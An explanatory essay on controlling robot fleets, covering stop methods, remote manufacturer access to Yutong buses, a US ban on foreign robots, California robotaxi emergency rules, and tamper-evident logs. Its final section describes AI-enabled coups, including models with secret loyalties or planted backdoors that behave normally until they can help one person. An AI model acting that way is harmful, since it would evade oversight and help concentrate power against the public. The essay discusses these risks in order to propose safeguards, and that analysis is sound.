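One remedy is to require two of three authorised people to approve any command to the whole fleet. If each person is independently available with probability $p$, the chance that at least two are available is

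$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

With $p$ = 95%, this gives 99.3%, so the operator can act more reliably than with a single approver. If a thief has a 1% chance of controlling each account, the same formula gives a 0.03% chance of controlling at least the two needed. Both results assume independence, which fails if all three people log in through the same system and a thief breaks into it.

### Three ways to stop a robot

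| Method | During a network outage | In the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|
| Stop button on the robot | Works if someone can reach it | Stops one robot at a time |
| Remote stop command | Does not arrive | Can stop the whole fleet |
| Permission that expires unless renewed | Stops robots once it runs out | Whoever controls renewal can stop the fleet or keep it running |

A button on the robot is the most dependable way to stop it, but someone has to be close enough to press it. That is easy in a kitchen but dangerous on an urban expressway. Strangers can press the button too, though it stops only that robot.

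A remote stop is most useful when the operator discovers a defect while the network is working. It can't reach a robot that has lost its connection, so the robot also needs to be able to respond safely on its own. China's new standard GB 44721-2026 applies this principle to cars.

A fleet-wide stop command can do harm even when it reaches the cars. If every car brakes immediately, they are left standing in traffic, as in Wuhan. For most purposes, it is better to command the fleet to park at the next safe place. Operators could reserve immediate braking for single cars, such as when someone is trapped underneath one.

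The management service can also limit how many cars staff can stop immediately each minute. If the limit is 100, an intruder whom the operator shuts out after five minutes can stop at most 500 cars in a fleet of 4,000. However, stopping the whole fleet in a real emergency would take 40 minutes. The service could exempt the order to park from the limit, since misusing it does less harm.

An expiring permission reverses the logic of a stop command, because the robot needs a regular message to keep working. A thief who jams the connection cannot run a stolen robot for long. But an outage has the same effect on honest operators, so the length of the permission matters. In this example, each robot renews its permission after a tenth of the time has passed:

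| Permission lasts | One-hour outage | Fifteen-hour outage | Longest a cut-off robot keeps working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | All robots stop | All robots stop | 5 minutes |
| 2 hours | None stop | All robots stop | 2 hours |
| 24 hours | None stop | None stop | 24 hours |

How long a robot's permission to operate should last depends on the robot. An armed drone might need a short permission, because a lost drone could kill someone, while a vacuum cleaner's could last for months. When a robotaxi's permission expires, the car should take no new trips and drive to a parking space rather than stop in traffic. Giving the cars permissions of different lengths would keep them from all looking for parking at once.

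This method needs a trustworthy clock inside the robot, since a thief who can set the clock back can extend the permission. It also doesn't protect against the person who issues the renewals, who can disable every robot by not renewing its permission.

### What a bus maker can reach

A manufacturer may keep access to vehicles it has sold. In 2025, Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. Both have human drivers. Testers took them underground to block external signals, according to Fortune (2025).

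Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong has direct digital access to each bus for software updates and diagnostics. This access extends to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates. The cameras on the buses had no internet connection, so they could not send images.

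Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible", according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said the unit handling the bus's data connection has no physical link to the steering, propulsion or brakes, and that updates require the bus operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions.

The two accounts overlap, despite the word "impossible". Both describe a remote connection for updates and diagnostics, and Ruter does not claim that Yutong could steer a bus. They differ over the battery and power supply. Ruter says the connection reaches them, but Yutong does not include them in its list. A loss of power could stop a bus even if nobody could control its brakes remotely.

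Ruter's test therefore demonstrated access but not a remote shutdown, and it produced no evidence that Yutong intends one. RSIS (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school, reports that Ruter found the buses to be a national security risk, which goes further than Ruter's own account. Sustainable Bus attributes the risk to remote updates rather than the country of origin, and notes that Mercedes' eIntouro bus has them too.

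Someone other than the maker might also have used such access. Experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese update platform that Yutong uses, and the platform's provider has since fixed them.

Ruter can protect these buses fairly easily because each has only one connection to the outside. Bus-News reports that removing the SIM card disconnects a bus immediately. Ruter is also introducing a way to delay incoming signals so that staff can inspect updates before they reach a bus. But delaying updates can postpone an urgent security repair, and a robotaxi without its SIM card would lose its dispatch service and remote helpers. Ruter expects the next generation of buses to be harder to isolate because their systems will be more closely connected.

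### US limits on foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator of radio equipment, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. FCC (2026) cites a finding by a group of security agencies that hostile actors could use data from such robots to spy on Americans or to "remotely commandeer the robots".

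New models on the list cannot get the radio authorisation required for sale in the United States. The measure covers humanoids and robot dogs, according to CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026), which puts China's share of the humanoid market at roughly 85%. It applies to every foreign country, but Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says China is widely understood to be the target. Companies may still import and sell models the FCC had already authorised.

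The Department of War can exempt a robot from the ban. A maker who wants an exemption must commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley. That month the FCC also granted its first waiver for a robot, which allows hardware changes to a model authorised before the ban.

The finding describes what foreign robots could do, and some of the access it describes already exists. Unitree's Go1 robot dogs, for example, have an undocumented remote-access program, though its purpose is still unclear. The ban does little about such robots already in use, because it doesn't end the maker's access to them.

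Moving a factory doesn't determine who can access its robots remotely. A humanoid built in Ohio may still accept updates signed with a key held in Shenzhen, and an American maker can have just as much access to its own fleet. Requiring that owners be able to see and block remote access would address the problem more directly, wherever the robot was built.

The ban also has an economic purpose. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said it would "secure America's critical supply chains". *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (Chan, 2026) quotes a Morningstar analyst who expects the ban to protect American developers from price competition without materially slowing China's humanoid industry.

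### California's emergency rules

California has given emergency workers some power over robotaxis, but not access to the company's own controls. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) established this power in section 38751 of the state's Vehicle Code. The governor approved the bill on 27 September 2024, and the section took effect on 1 July 2026. The 30-second limit that a San Francisco supervisor cited after the December 2025 blackout was therefore not yet in force when the blackout happened.

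The section applies to companies whose vehicles drive without a human operator inside. Its main duties are:

- **Telephone line:** A remote human operator must answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, at any hour when one of the company's vehicles is on a public road.
- **Voice link in the car:** An official standing beside the car must also be able to reach a remote operator within 30 seconds.
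- **Control of the car:** The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.
- **Emergency areas:** Within two minutes of receiving an official's message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The two minutes apply only to the company's instruction. A robotaxi in a traffic jam may take much longer to leave, and one with an empty battery can't leave. Heavy goods vehicles are exempt from the voice link requirement, but the requirements for the telephone line and the orders to avoid an area still apply to them.

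Meeting the 30-second limit doesn't necessarily require a large team. San Francisco's emergency department called Waymo's hotline 31 times during the blackout. At ten minutes each, the calls would have taken about five hours in total, which a few people could have handled over the evening unless most of the calls came at once. But those people would have to be free from handling the cars' own requests for help, and other agencies may be calling at the same time.

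Each order to avoid an area must state how long it lasts, which limits the damage if officials forget to lift it. Officials can also extend the order. A car that loses its connection after receiving the order can still obey it until it expires, but won't receive an extension. A car that was already offline when the order was sent won't receive it.

Dispatchers, police officers and other first responders can all send these orders, which makes the system fast but increases the chance of a mistake or abuse. An officer could, for instance, clear robotaxis and their cameras away from a protest. The section limits the orders to emergencies but sets no method for checking that a message is genuine. A company has 30 business days to prepare for messages from a new official, and the two could agree on a method in that time.

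A company must certify that it complies with the telephone, voice and control duties before California renews its permit or lets it expand. According to the DMV's announcement of 28 April 2026, a company whose cars violate an emergency area also risks restrictions or suspension.

Another law, Senate Bill 1246, adds fines of up to $10,000 when a robotaxi obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout would have exceeded that limit. International Business Times UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026) reports that the law also requires stronger operator support from 2028. In July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill in Congress for nationwide standards, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

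### How Waymo's stoppage count became public

Officials can order a car to move, but they depend on the operator's records to learn how often cars get stuck. After the blackout, Waymo was at first unwilling to share those records.

On 9 January 2026, California's Public Utilities Commission asked how many Waymo cars had stalled. Company representative Jack Stoddard acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which the cars had obstructed first responders. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reports that he cited trade secrets and declined to give a total or a timeline. The Voice of San Francisco cites a San Francisco Chronicle report that a judge reprimanded the company for withholding the number.

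Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed 1,593 stops in written answers to the commission. It called the disclosure voluntary and said it was not waiving confidentiality for stoppage data in its quarterly reports or elsewhere. The commission receives such data regularly, but the public may have to argue again for the release of the next figure.

Waymo has some reason to be cautious, since a competitor could use detailed stoppage data to work out where its cars struggle, and a raw count includes stops in ordinary traffic. But a citywide total for one evening reveals little about how the software works, and San Francisco needed it to judge how much of the disruption came from robotaxis. Publishing totals soon after a major incident and giving the details only to the regulator would address most of Waymo's concerns and the city's.

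Besides numbers, Smith wants Waymo to explain what happened and why, including what it does not yet know, and to report when it has made the promised changes.

California's new rules give the regulator more information. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company applying to deploy driverless cars to summarise every immobilisation in the previous 12 months. Its safety case, the structured argument that its cars are safe enough, must also cover remote assistance. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a description of what triggers a request for assistance, how long answers take, and the average and maximum latency.

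A regulator also needs to know that nobody has changed the records. The operator can add to each log entry a short code computed from that entry and the code before it. Changing an old entry then changes every later code. If the operator sends the regulator the latest code each day, the log itself can stay confidential, and an inspector who opens it a year later can detect any alteration. The method doesn't reveal events the operator never recorded.

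### Could automated forces help a few people seize power?

The stakes are much higher when the robots carry weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, and replacing them with machines could remove that check.

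A coup that needs fewer people is easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about the plan has an independent 1% chance of warning the authorities. If 1,000 people are involved, a warning is almost certain, but if only ten are, the chance is about 10%. Real soldiers influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a smaller group still has this advantage.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects the likeliest to attempt this, even in established democracies. It concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks, and identifies three risk factors:

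1. **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state could have military systems built to put his or her orders above the law.
2. **Secret loyalty.** Someone could train a model to behave normally until it had the chance to help a particular person. Researchers have already planted comparable backdoors in robot models.
3. **Exclusive access.** A few people at one company or in one government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

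Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that independent experts audit the models for secret loyalties. They also propose that security measures restrict a company's senior executives as well as outsiders. They say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers, and no single person should direct enough of it to stage a coup. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, Davidson also discussed monitoring, services that limit what each customer can use a model for, and AI that supports checks and balances.

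One objection is that the robots needed for such a coup don't exist. Companies shipped only about 15,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to Chan, and most of Amazon's million warehouse robots only carry things. Robots also need people to charge, repair and arm them, and those people can refuse, as soldiers can. These are good reasons not to expect a robot coup soon. But the shortage of capable robots matters less for armed drones, which don't need hands or legs, and mechanics may not know a machine's next mission, so they may not know when to refuse.

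If a model can refuse orders, as proposed, a disputed election could leave it choosing between two people who both claim to be the lawful commander, and a wrong choice could decide the outcome. An army that fears unjustified refusals in battle will also be reluctant to buy such a model. A narrower rule would keep machines inactive while the legal authority is in dispute and bar them from ever acting against either side on their own judgement. That could help, but an attacker could then disable an army by creating a dispute.

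Spreading control among several suppliers also has drawbacks, because it leaves more models to secure and more places where a dangerous capability can leak. People who worry most about AI acting against everyone's wishes may prefer one closely guarded project. But a leader who relied on AI to seize power would have few people left to keep that AI under control, so the same attempt could lead to both a seizure of power and an AI that acts against everyone's wishes.

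The limit on how many armed machines one person may command is the easiest of these safeguards to defend, because it doesn't depend on a model applying the law correctly. It would also contain the damage from a stolen password or a mistaken order. A government could adopt it while its automated forces are still small, before any commander relies on controlling all of them.
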